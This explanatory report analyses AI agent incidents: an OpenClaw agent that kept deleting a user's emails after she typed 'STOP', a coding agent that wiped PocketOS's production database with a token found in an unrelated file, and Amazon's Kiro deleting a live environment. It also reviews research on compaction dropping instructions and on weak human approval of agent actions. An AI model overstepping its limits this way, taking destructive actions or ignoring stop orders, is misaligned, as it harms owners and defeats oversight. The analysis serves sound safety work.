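Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue sent the agent four messages. She asked what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept running commands, so she ran to her Mac mini and ended its processes. The agent had permission to trash her emails, and nothing in her account suggests an intruder. Deleting the emails was still a compromised decision, because she had told it to wait.

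Yue says the large inbox triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. Her posts don't show the summary, so her account is the only evidence for this. The agent's later explanation fits poorly with hers. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she asked whether it remembered her telling it not to act without approval, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question had just repeated the instruction, and a model can produce a fluent confession without any record of why it acted, so the reply is weak evidence about the cause. The reply is also the source of the widely repeated figure of "hundreds of emails".

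PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* raised the possibility that none of it was real, partly because Yue never sent the word "stop" by itself. That seems unlikely, and researchers have since reproduced the failure she described.

### How a summary drops a restriction

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, which engineers measure in tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word). Every email an agent opens adds to its history. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the usual trigger for compaction as

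ℓ(H) ≥ α × L

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history, L is the size of the window and α is a fraction that the software's makers choose. With a window of 200,000 tokens and α = 0.75, compaction starts at 150,000.

The software then asks a model, often the same one that runs the agent, to summarize the older part of the history. It replaces the older messages with the summary, usually keeps the most recent messages unchanged, and lets the agent continue. The full history stays on disk, according to OpenClaw's current documentation (*Compaction*), but the model reads only the shortened version at its next step.

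Suppose the summary cuts a 150,000-token history to 5,000 tokens, and the history contains one restriction of 15 tokens. At that ratio the restriction would shrink to half a token, so in practice the summary either states it or omits it. Stating it in full would take up only 0.3% of the summary, so whether it is kept depends mainly on whether the model writing the summary identifies it as important. If the summary only describes the task as clearing out old newsletters, with 200 emails left to check, the agent has enough information to continue but no instruction to wait.

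Real summaries can be much shorter. In Wang and colleagues' tests, compaction shortened 100,000-token histories by a factor of 182 on average, to about 550 tokens. A long task may also need several compactions. Each new summary builds on the last, so a restriction has to survive all of them. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping the restriction, the chance that it survives five is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

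Yue may have learned little about this risk from her weeks of success with the test inbox. Wang and colleagues built a mailbox of 460 emails that came to about 157,000 tokens, or 340 per email. At that rate, an inbox of 50 emails would take up only 17,000 tokens and probably never trigger compaction.

### Experiments on lost instructions

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on Yue's case. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a mailbox and tools to list, read and delete emails. The user asked the agent to suggest emails to delete and told it to wait for approval before acting. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted user wrote a phrase such as "Keep going", which did not authorise any deletion.

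In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary dropped the restriction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with two of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept it. The 100 sessions were not all independent, because the researchers produced 20 compacted histories and continued each one five times. Still, the agent had obeyed the instruction throughout a very long history, so length alone doesn't explain the change. Without the restriction, the agent could reasonably have taken "Keep going" as permission to delete emails.

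Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule when it could read the full history. After one compaction, which condensed the history into a summary, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. The summaries were deliberately short. In a separate test, models broke the rules in 7% of runs when summaries were limited to 300 words and 28% when they were limited to 15.

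Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. This is how often the agent broke the rule, with 15 runs for each combination:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main test largely because it wrote good summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries instead, it broke the rule in more than half of the runs. An owner who checks only how well an agent follows instructions could therefore miss the most important component, the one that writes the summaries.

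After compaction, violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as the prohibition on revealing a customer's social security number. Models already learn to follow the general rules in training, but they can't learn there that one particular owner wants to approve every deletion.

Stronger models also lose restrictions, though to very different degrees. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The models were explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist.

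Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the users' requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has written, while a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. These figures count omissions, not harmful actions. In the programming task, the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't be why they started.

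### A typed "stop" and a stop switch

Yue's orders to stop probably had the same weakness as her original instruction. An ordinary message to a running agent is added to its context alongside the summary, the task and the latest results, so it can make another deletion less likely but can't rule one out. When Wang and colleagues repeated the restriction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one failure, it wrote something resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation while it was already deleting.

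A typed order can also arrive too late, because the model can't read anything new until its current command has finished. A comment in Yue's screenshots mentioned looping until everything old was gone. If that loop ran inside a single command, her messages couldn't have had any effect until it ended.

OpenClaw had a stop command that bypassed the model. PC Gamer quotes a reply telling Yue that a message containing only "stop" aborts whatever the agent is doing, and *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the command is hard-coded. Within days of the incident, OpenClaw's release notes (2026) listed "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" as new stop commands. This suggests that at least two of Yue's three orders had reached the model as ordinary text.

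The software still requires the whole message to match a stop phrase. That prevents a request such as "stop suggesting receipts" from ending the task, but "Stop don't do anything" might still fail to end it. With a clearly marked stop button, a panicking owner wouldn't have to guess the right words.

Unlike either kind of message, a permission block outside the model does not depend on the model's output. Once the owner has withdrawn the agent's permission to delete emails, the mail service rejects every attempt, whatever the model's context contains. Ending the processes on the Mac mini also worked regardless of the model's output, because no program was left to carry out its commands.

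### Which fix suits which restriction

Software can protect a restriction by pinning it, which means storing it outside the history and adding it back word for word after every compaction. In Chen's main test, pinning took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. In another test, agents with pinned rules still completed 99% of the actions the rules allowed.

The software can pin a restriction only after a person or program has recognised it. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and keep a separate list of restrictions. The list captured 90% to 95% of them, depending on the type of task, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary compaction. It captured 88% of restrictions on actions, such as Yue's.

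A pinned restriction is still text that the model can fail to follow. Chen's perfect result came from agents making a single decision, whereas the agents in the inbox experiment got only one reminder and then continued for many steps under repeated prompts to keep going. Chen also found that agents broke pinned rules in 17% of runs when a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and cancelled them.

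OpenClaw now has some protection of this kind. According to its current documentation, it keeps a copy of the active request through repeated compactions, although the copy has a length limit and newer messages can update it. After the incident, Yue's agent also reported saving her rule in a memory file, which Tom's Hardware describes as effectively surviving compaction. That would help the next time the agent works on an inbox, if the model follows the saved rule.

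Read-only access would have protected Yue better, because the agent needed to read her mail to make suggestions but didn't need to delete anything. Its permission to delete was an example of excessive agency. The mail service would have to enforce the limit. Hiding the delete tool might not be enough, because the agent could run commands on Yue's computer, where another program might hold a key with full access. Read-only access is less convenient, since the owner has to delete the messages or grant another permission later.

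A stop switch can interrupt mistakes that the owner did not foresee, but only after someone notices them. An agent that trashed two emails a second would trash 360 in the three minutes between Yue's first message and her last. Owners can usually recover trashed messages for a while, but many other actions are harder to reverse. Yue happened to be watching, but if the task had run overnight, the agent could have kept deleting emails until morning unless the software stopped it automatically after a set number of deletions.

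Permissions work best for restrictions that software can check, such as "delete nothing". They are much less useful for "keep anything that might matter for my taxes", because the model has to judge each email. Pinning is the better option there. Software can easily check Yue's instruction to wait for approval. The agent could read the inbox with read-only access and give her a list, and a simple program could then delete exactly the messages she ticked. Because the agent couldn't delete anything itself, her approval would still be necessary even if every summary left out her instruction.

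## A coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database

Summer Yue had chosen to connect her agent to her email. Two months later, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small software company, using access that the company's founder says he never meant to give it.

### What happened

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane says he was using Cursor, a popular coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found login details that didn't match.

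The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which is Railway's name for a virtual disk. It needed an access token, which programs use in place of a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single command, and within nine seconds the agent had deleted the production database, which held the live records of every customer.

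Developers often clear a broken test database and rebuild it, so the plan might have been harmless if the volume had held only test data. Railway calls it a production volume, while LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue!* (2026) reports that staging and production shared it. If they did, PocketOS had not fully separated its test environment from its live one.

The deletion took place on Friday 24 April, though some sources date it to 25 April. Crane wrote on 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon, a Friday, and one day after a Railway announcement on 23 April. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry also gives 24 April.

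### Two accounts of the damage

When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, the damage looked permanent. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, so its customers had lost every newer reservation. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of people who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newest customers were still in its billing system but no longer had an account.

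Crane reasonably believed that the deletion had also destroyed the recent backups, since Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. But in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab says the company recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message of 27 April in which Crane confirms the recovery.

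Both men may have accurately described what they could see. A backup that the customer can't see or restore doesn't help until the provider finds it. It's also unclear how safe the ordinary backups were. Abdelwahab says Railway has since added a delay before it deletes backups, which suggests that the agent's request had started to delete them too. He doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

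Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but Crane's post gives 30 hours as the time he had been waiting for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then, his customers were working again, but with large gaps in their records. According to Computing, full recovery took two days.

### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it hadn't checked, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this reply as an admission and took the title of his post from it.

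But the model had the command, its disastrous result and a set of safety rules in its context, so it was likely to produce a confession whatever had led it to run the command. The reply is therefore no better as evidence than the one OpenClaw gave Yue. Some of the agent's claims can be checked against the session's log, which should show whether it opened Railway's documentation before it acted, but no log could confirm that it "guessed".

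In its confession, the agent treated the deletion as a breach of a rule that, as quoted, didn't cover it. The rule prohibited destructive git commands, which change the stored history of a project's code, but the deletion was a web request to Railway. Crane says PocketOS also had its own project rules, and one of those may have applied. Still, an owner who trusted the confession might conclude that the agent had disobeyed a clear rule, when the rule may have had a gap.

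*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, describes cases in which confident, polished explanations misled people into approving harmful actions. Crane's agent explained itself only after deleting the database, but a fluent explanation can mislead investigators just as easily.

### Why Railway's software accepted the request

The agent sent its command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control a customer's servers and data. The command was correctly written and named an existing volume. The token was genuine and covered the whole account, including that volume, so Railway's software deleted it, as it would have for any program with that token. Nothing in the request showed that Crane had made the token for web domains, or that the agent was supposed to be working on a test copy.

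Deleting the volume was a compromised decision, because the software allowed it but Crane would have refused if asked. A vulnerability scan could have found every program up to date, and Railway's log would have shown a valid request from PocketOS's own account.

On Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their accounts, a customer has to confirm a deletion and then has 48 hours to undo it. The API deleted the volume immediately, and the customer couldn't undo it. This difference probably seemed reasonable when the API's users were scripts, because a script runs only the commands that somebody wrote in advance. An agent also uses the API but chooses its commands as it goes, so it can make the kind of mistake a person makes, without the protection Railway built for people.

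Crane says that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told him this "shouldn't be possible" and that the company had evaluations for it. Railway continuously tests its own agent, which has to submit destructive changes for review. But the agent that deleted the volume belonged to a different company and called the API directly, so tests of Railway's agent could not have shown how it would behave.

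Cursor also advertises protection against commands that could destroy a production environment. Neither Crane nor Railway explains why it didn't work here. A filter for dangerous commands might not have recognised the deletion inside an ordinary web request. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

### Excessive agency and least agency

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever caused the model to go wrong. An attacker may have tricked it, or it may simply have made a mistake. OWASP traces the problem to excess functionality (the tools an agent has), excess permissions and excess autonomy (its freedom to act without approval). According to Akamai, a security company, the 2026 edition keeps this division.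 All three were present at PocketOS:

| Excess | Example from OWASP | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A tool for reading documents can also change and delete them | The agent could send any command to any web service |
| Permissions | A tool for reading a database logs in with an account that can also delete records | A token made for web domains could delete volumes |
| Freedom to act | A tool deletes a user's documents without asking the user | Nobody had to approve the deletion |

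Fixing any one of these properly would have stopped the deletion, but some fixes limit an agent's usefulness more than others. OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command, and to provide narrow ones instead. A mail assistant is still useful if it can only read mail, but a coding agent needs to run commands to build and test software. At PocketOS, it would have been easier to reduce the agent's permissions or its freedom to act than to stop it from running commands.

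Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token with narrower permissions was available. Crane says that every token had full control of the account and that customers had been asking for limited ones for years. Abdelwahab says Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and that customers can limit a project token to one environment. He accepts that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

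These claims can be reconciled, because Abdelwahab lists limits on where a token works, while Crane also wanted limits on what it can do there. A token restricted to staging would have protected the production volume. But Crane needed a token to manage his live service's domains, and that token would presumably have had to work in production. Unless Railway could also restrict it to domain changes, even the narrowest suitable token might have allowed the same deletion.

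Limiting an agent's freedom to act is also harder than it seems. Crane complains that Railway didn't ask anyone to type "DELETE" before it erased the volume, but an agent can type "DELETE" too. He therefore demands a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent by text message or email. Approval from a second person would work similarly.

Least agency means giving an agent only the autonomy its task requires. It goes further than the older rule of "least privilege", which limits each account to the access it needs. ThreatLocker, a security vendor, explains it as limiting what an agent can invoke, under what conditions, and what it can do without oversight. An agent restricted to staging might have exactly the right permissions and still have too much agency if it were free to erase test data whenever something got in its way. Under least agency, the PocketOS agent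 would have reported the mismatched login details to Crane and waited.

The agent had been given written rules that were supposed to have some of this effect. Crane concludes from their failure that such rules are only advice, and that the systems receiving an agent's requests have to enforce limits. OWASP similarly advises developers to have those systems, rather than the model, decide what is allowed. Written rules may well prevent many bad decisions, but like the instruction that Yue's agent lost, they work only if the model has them in its context and follows them.

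### How rare errors add up

Suppose an agent makes a disastrous mistake in only one of every 10,000 tasks. If p is the chance of such a mistake in one task, n is the number of tasks, and the tasks are independent, then

chance of at least one mistake = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1/10,000, this gives:

| Tasks | Average number of mistakes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
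| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

The chance of at least one mistake in 10,000 tasks is 63% rather than 100% because mistakes aren't spread evenly. Some sets of 10,000 tasks contain two or three mistakes, and others contain none.

A developer who finishes five tasks a day takes about eight years to complete 10,000. Twenty agents that each finish 50 a day take ten days. A company could therefore replace its developers with agents that make fewer mistakes per task and still have disasters more often.

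Crane stresses that he was using a leading model on its most expensive tier, so he could hardly have avoided the problem by buying a better one. Better models do reduce the risk. If the error rate fell to one in 100,000, the chance of at least one mistake in 10,000 tasks would fall from 63% to 9.5%. But if the company then gave its agents ten times as much work, the chance would return to 63%.

Errors this rare are also hard to rule out by testing. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 tasks in a row without a disaster, because an agent with exactly that rate would get through 30,000 by luck only 5% of the time. A few months of good experience at a small company is much weaker evidence. The test tasks would also have to resemble real ones, including problems such as a failed login.

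The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and nobody has published a real figure for mistakes like the one at PocketOS. Crane lists earlier cases in which Cursor's agent deleted people's files, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. These reports show that such mistakes keep happening, but we can't calculate a rate from them because nobody reports the tasks that went well.

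Real tasks aren't fully independent either. If a password expires and 20 agents fail to log in on the same morning, they may all try the same bad fix. The average number of mistakes could stay the same, but they would happen together, so the company would have more months with no disaster and a few with many.

### Reducing the loss instead of the error rate

Railway changed its API within days of the incident. Deletions through the API now have the same 48-hour delay as those on the dashboard, and customers can undo them during that time. The change makes some of an agent's bad decisions much less harmful, though it doesn't improve the decisions themselves.

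Suppose that losing a database costs a company 100,000 dollars and that its agents make one such mistake per 10,000 tasks. Without a delay, the expected loss over 10,000 tasks is 100,000 dollars. Now suppose that the company can undo a deletion at a cost of 500 dollars in lost time, and that somebody notices within 48 hours in 95% of cases. The expected loss is then

0.95 × 500 + 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,475 dollars

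The agents still make one mistake per 10,000 tasks, but the average mistake costs about one-eighteenth as much. To get the same benefit from a better model, the company would need one that made about one-eighteenth as many mistakes.

Most of the remaining loss comes from the 5% of cases in which nobody notices in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes because his customers' whole business depended on the database. A company might take weeks to notice the loss of a volume it used only for annual tax reports. A volume deleted on a Friday afternoon would also be gone for good by Sunday afternoon, before many companies' staff returned to work.

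The delay also has to apply to every route an agent can use. Railway already had a delay in April, but it failed to protect PocketOS because the API bypassed it. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a newer service with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. A fixed set of tools limits what an agent can do, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. It could also bypass the new service by using an old account-wide token left in a file.

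Delaying deletions is usually less of a burden than having a person approve them. If a company's agents make 1,000 proper deletions in a year and a person spends a minute approving each, that takes almost 17 hours, and the person may soon start approving them without looking. A delay takes nobody's time and only requires storing the deleted data for two more days. It would be a drawback mainly when a company had to erase something quickly, such as personal data that it should never have collected.

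Many harmful actions can't be undone like this. When the Meta employee followed an agent's advice and exposed sensitive data to other staff, removing their access couldn't make them forget anything they had read. A company can hold a bank transfer or an email to a customer in a queue for an hour, but it may be unable to get it back once it's sent. For these actions, the company has to require approval beforehand or withhold the agent's permission to take them.

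### Was this just bad access control?

Many people who responded to Crane's post thought the AI agent was the less important part of the story. Computing reports that users on X blamed PocketOS as much as Cursor and Railway. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says the failure began when the agent could work with production-level access. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists on digital security, drew the familiar lessons that agents should have very limited permissions and that everyone should keep more than one kind of backup.

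Much of this criticism is fair. PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read, and it had no recent backup outside Railway. Railway had made it easy to create such a token and provided no way to undo a deletion made through its API. An intruder or a careless employee could have deleted the database in the same way. A thorough access review or penetration test might well have found the token, so PocketOS is a less clear example of a technically secure system than a refund agent that applies an outdated policy.

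The criticism is less convincing when it implies that PocketOS knowingly gave an agent control of its live database. By Crane's account, he gave the agent a task in staging, and it found the token by itself. The token was just as powerful before the agent read the file, but a developer who found it would have been unlikely to use it to delete a disk over a failed login, and would probably have asked a colleague first. People's ordinary caution had been making up for weak access control. Abdelwahab makes a similar point about Railway's API, writing that agents are stretching the assumptions behind it.

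Better access control would also have left part of the problem unsolved. Suppose PocketOS had an agent whose job was to delete unused test volumes, with a token that worked only in staging. The agent would need permission to delete volumes and would pass any access review. It might then delete a volume that looked unused but held a colleague's work for the week. That would still be a compromised decision, even though the agent had only the permissions its job required. The company would lose a week of one person's work instead of its customers' reservations, and with a 48-hour delay before deletion it might lose nothing.

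When OWASP announced the 2026 edition of its list for language-model applications, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, said security must assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled. He wants enforceable controls on what these systems can "access, decide and do". Railway's software could control access by rejecting a token and control actions by delaying a deletion. To control the decision itself, it would have needed the agent's reason for deleting the volume, but the request contained only a token and the volume's number.

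## An agent with an engineer's permissions at Amazon Web Services

In December 2025, an agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, interrupted Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their AWS spending. The agent reportedly worked with the permissions of the engineer using it, so it did not need to look for a powerful token like the one the PocketOS agent found by chance. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause of the interruption.

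### Two accounts of the interruption

The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon launched in July 2025 and also sells to customers. The Financial Times relied on unnamed employees. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

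An environment is the set of servers, settings and connections that a service runs on. Deleting a live environment leaves customers without the service until software rebuilds it. Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault* describes Kiro's task as fixing a minor bug, which would make the deletion look out of proportion. The other reports don't include that detail.

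In a published rebuttal, Amazon blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the event. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh, reporting for Reuters, cite a spokesperson who said the event occurred in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. In a statement quoted by Neowin, Amazon says the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". An AWS role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job.

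The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon calls the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company, so both sides seem to accept that it occurred.

Amazon agrees that an AI tool was involved in the Cost Explorer interruption, although it calls this a "coincidence" in a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. In its rebuttal, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro chose the deletion or say how long the interruption lasted. It calls the interruption "brief", which doesn't fit 13 hours well, though customers who check their costs once a week might not have noticed.

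### Testing the two explanations

Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. If the role alone explains the incident, engineers who use such roles by hand should cause similar interruptions about as often per change as agents do. Engineers with the same role and task should delete live environments much less often if Kiro's judgment made the difference.

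Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Checking this would require knowing how many changes its agents and engineers make and how many go wrong, and nobody has published those numbers.

Amazon says that Kiro, by default, requests authorisation before every action, so either the engineer had changed that setting or somebody approved the deletion. The record of Kiro's session could show which happened. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which fits the first possibility better. The difference matters for prevention, because if somebody did approve the deletion, another request for approval might have been granted too.

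"User error" and "the agent chose badly" can both be true. Either a narrower role, which would have blocked the deletion, or a better decision by Kiro would have kept Cost Explorer running. Picking one as the cause is mostly a choice about which to fix or whom to blame. Amazon has a commercial reason to defend Kiro, and some of its employees were reluctant to use AI tools because of the risk of error, so neither side is neutral. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses the company of blaming its engineers to protect the product.

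Amazon's wording also doesn't make clear who made the error. If the permissions were broader than expected, the engineer may not have known what the role allowed, and somebody else may have configured it. The fault could then lie with whoever set up the role, or with a company that let people use it without checking.

### Inherited permissions and the missing second person

The newspaper's sources said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. This is convenient because nobody has to set up a separate account for the agent, and the agent can help with anything the engineer is allowed to do.

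But an engineer's role has to cover the whole job, including rare emergencies. Suppose the role allows 200 kinds of operation and fixing a particular bug requires ten. An engineer fixing the bug by hand would probably never consider the other 190. An agent that inherits the role can use any of them while trying to fix the bug. Under least agency, it would get only the ten. An access review might not reveal that the agent has more access than it needs, because the engineer needs the role and the agent has no permissions of its own to review. If the log records only the role, investigators may also struggle to tell the agent's actions from the engineer's.

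Before a human engineer changes a live system, a colleague would normally read a description of the change and approve it. The colleague didn't choose the change and has no stake in finishing the task quickly. For Cost Explorer, it might have been enough for a colleague to ask whether this was the live environment and what customers would see during the rebuild.

According to the employees cited in Landymore's *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, the engineers in both incidents didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would. None of the reports explains why. The rule may have applied only to changes that engineers formally submitted, so an agent working inside an engineer's session could have bypassed it. Treating the agent's actions as the engineer's would also have hidden that the person responsible for the change had not necessarily chosen it. Whatever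 the reason, deleting a whole environment seems to have received less scrutiny than a small manual change normally would.

According to Landymore, Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and Engadget reports that managers tracked adoption closely. Developers could meet that target without letting an agent work on a live system, but the company was encouraging them to use these tools before it had made sure a second person would review the riskiest results.

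### What Amazon changed

After the incident, AWS introduced training for staff and "mandatory peer review for production access". The Decoder argues that this fits poorly with blaming user error.​

The new rule suggests that the problem went beyond one engineer. But a company can tighten its rules and still blame a person's mistake, since reviews are meant to catch such mistakes.

Amazon's phrase could mean that a colleague must approve each change to a live system, or only that a colleague must approve a person's access to it. Quinn interprets the phrase as a review of AI-generated changes, but Amazon's sentence doesn't mention AI. If colleagues review only access, an agent with a properly approved role could still delete an environment. The rule may also apply only to AWS, since Amazon's retail business said in March 2026 that it did not require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes.

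### How often people refuse an agent's request

Amazon's defence that Kiro asks for authorisation by default holds only if people keep the default and read the requests. The best evidence on both points comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A quarter of its interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The Decoder reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users do so more often.

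When Claude Code asks for permission, users approve 97% of requests. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. To measure attention, a tester has to insert a request that people should refuse.

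In an Anthropic test, 1,053 paid testers each received a permission request for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Nothing dangerous would run if they approved it. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so developers with something to lose might do better. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start. The company used the results to argue for replacing most requests with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

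*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than the others. The sample doesn't represent developers in general, but the difference between reviewing code and reviewing actions applies directly to Kiro, because somebody could read every line of code an agent wrote and still miss a command that deleted the environment.

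Some requests also give people too little information to make a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products likewise show only a bare command.

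*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that people may keep approving an agent's requests out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, rather than because they trust it more. A manager who removes a check because engineers always approve may be mistaking tired approvals for evidence that the agent is safe.

### Saving approval for important actions

One possible remedy is to ask people only about actions that could do serious harm. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a version of this with 113 people who were not software professionals. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and a second had a model review them. The third set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: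 spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every action. People in the group with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then often said yes when the agent asked. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in their group.

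This is a reason not to assume that fewer requests make people more careful. It is weaker evidence about engineers, who may face hundreds of requests, because 18 are probably too few to cause much fatigue. Yan also counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, though some participants may have welcomed the extra help.

Claude Code's users provide some evidence to the contrary, rejecting 39% of the plans it presents compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may look harder at plans because they are less frequent and easier to understand. But a user can reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people detect danger.

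Even without fatigue, approval may be weak. If s is the share of dangerous actions that a filter sends to a person, and c is the share of those that the person refuses, then

share stopped = s × c

If s = 0.9 and c = 0.17, the rate for Anthropic's testers early in a session, people would stop about 15% of dangerous actions, three times the 5% rate after many requests. To stop 80%, they would have to refuse 89% of the dangerous actions they saw. Sending people fewer requests can't achieve that if they don't recognise the danger even when they are fresh.

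Better displays may help supervisors less than hoped. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Supervision worked better in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), where people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They often succeeded by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected. To do that, a supervisor has to know what the agent should be doing, which is easier on a shopping site than during a long repair to a cloud service.

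None of these experiments tested approval by a second engineer. A colleague who knows the live system and sees only a few important requests could do much better than Anthropic's testers, but that advantage depends on the workload. Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of 12 changes a day, or two hours in total. If agents increase the number to 60, reviewing them with the same care takes ten hours. The team then has to find more reviewers, make fewer changes or review them less carefully. Quinn points out that Amazon had been laying off thousands of the people who would do this reviewing.

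One way to keep the work manageable is to have software handle routine requests and colleagues review only changes that could interrupt a service. Although Anthropic argues against manual approval, it similarly advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Deleting the environment behind Cost Explorer would have been such a change.

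## An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

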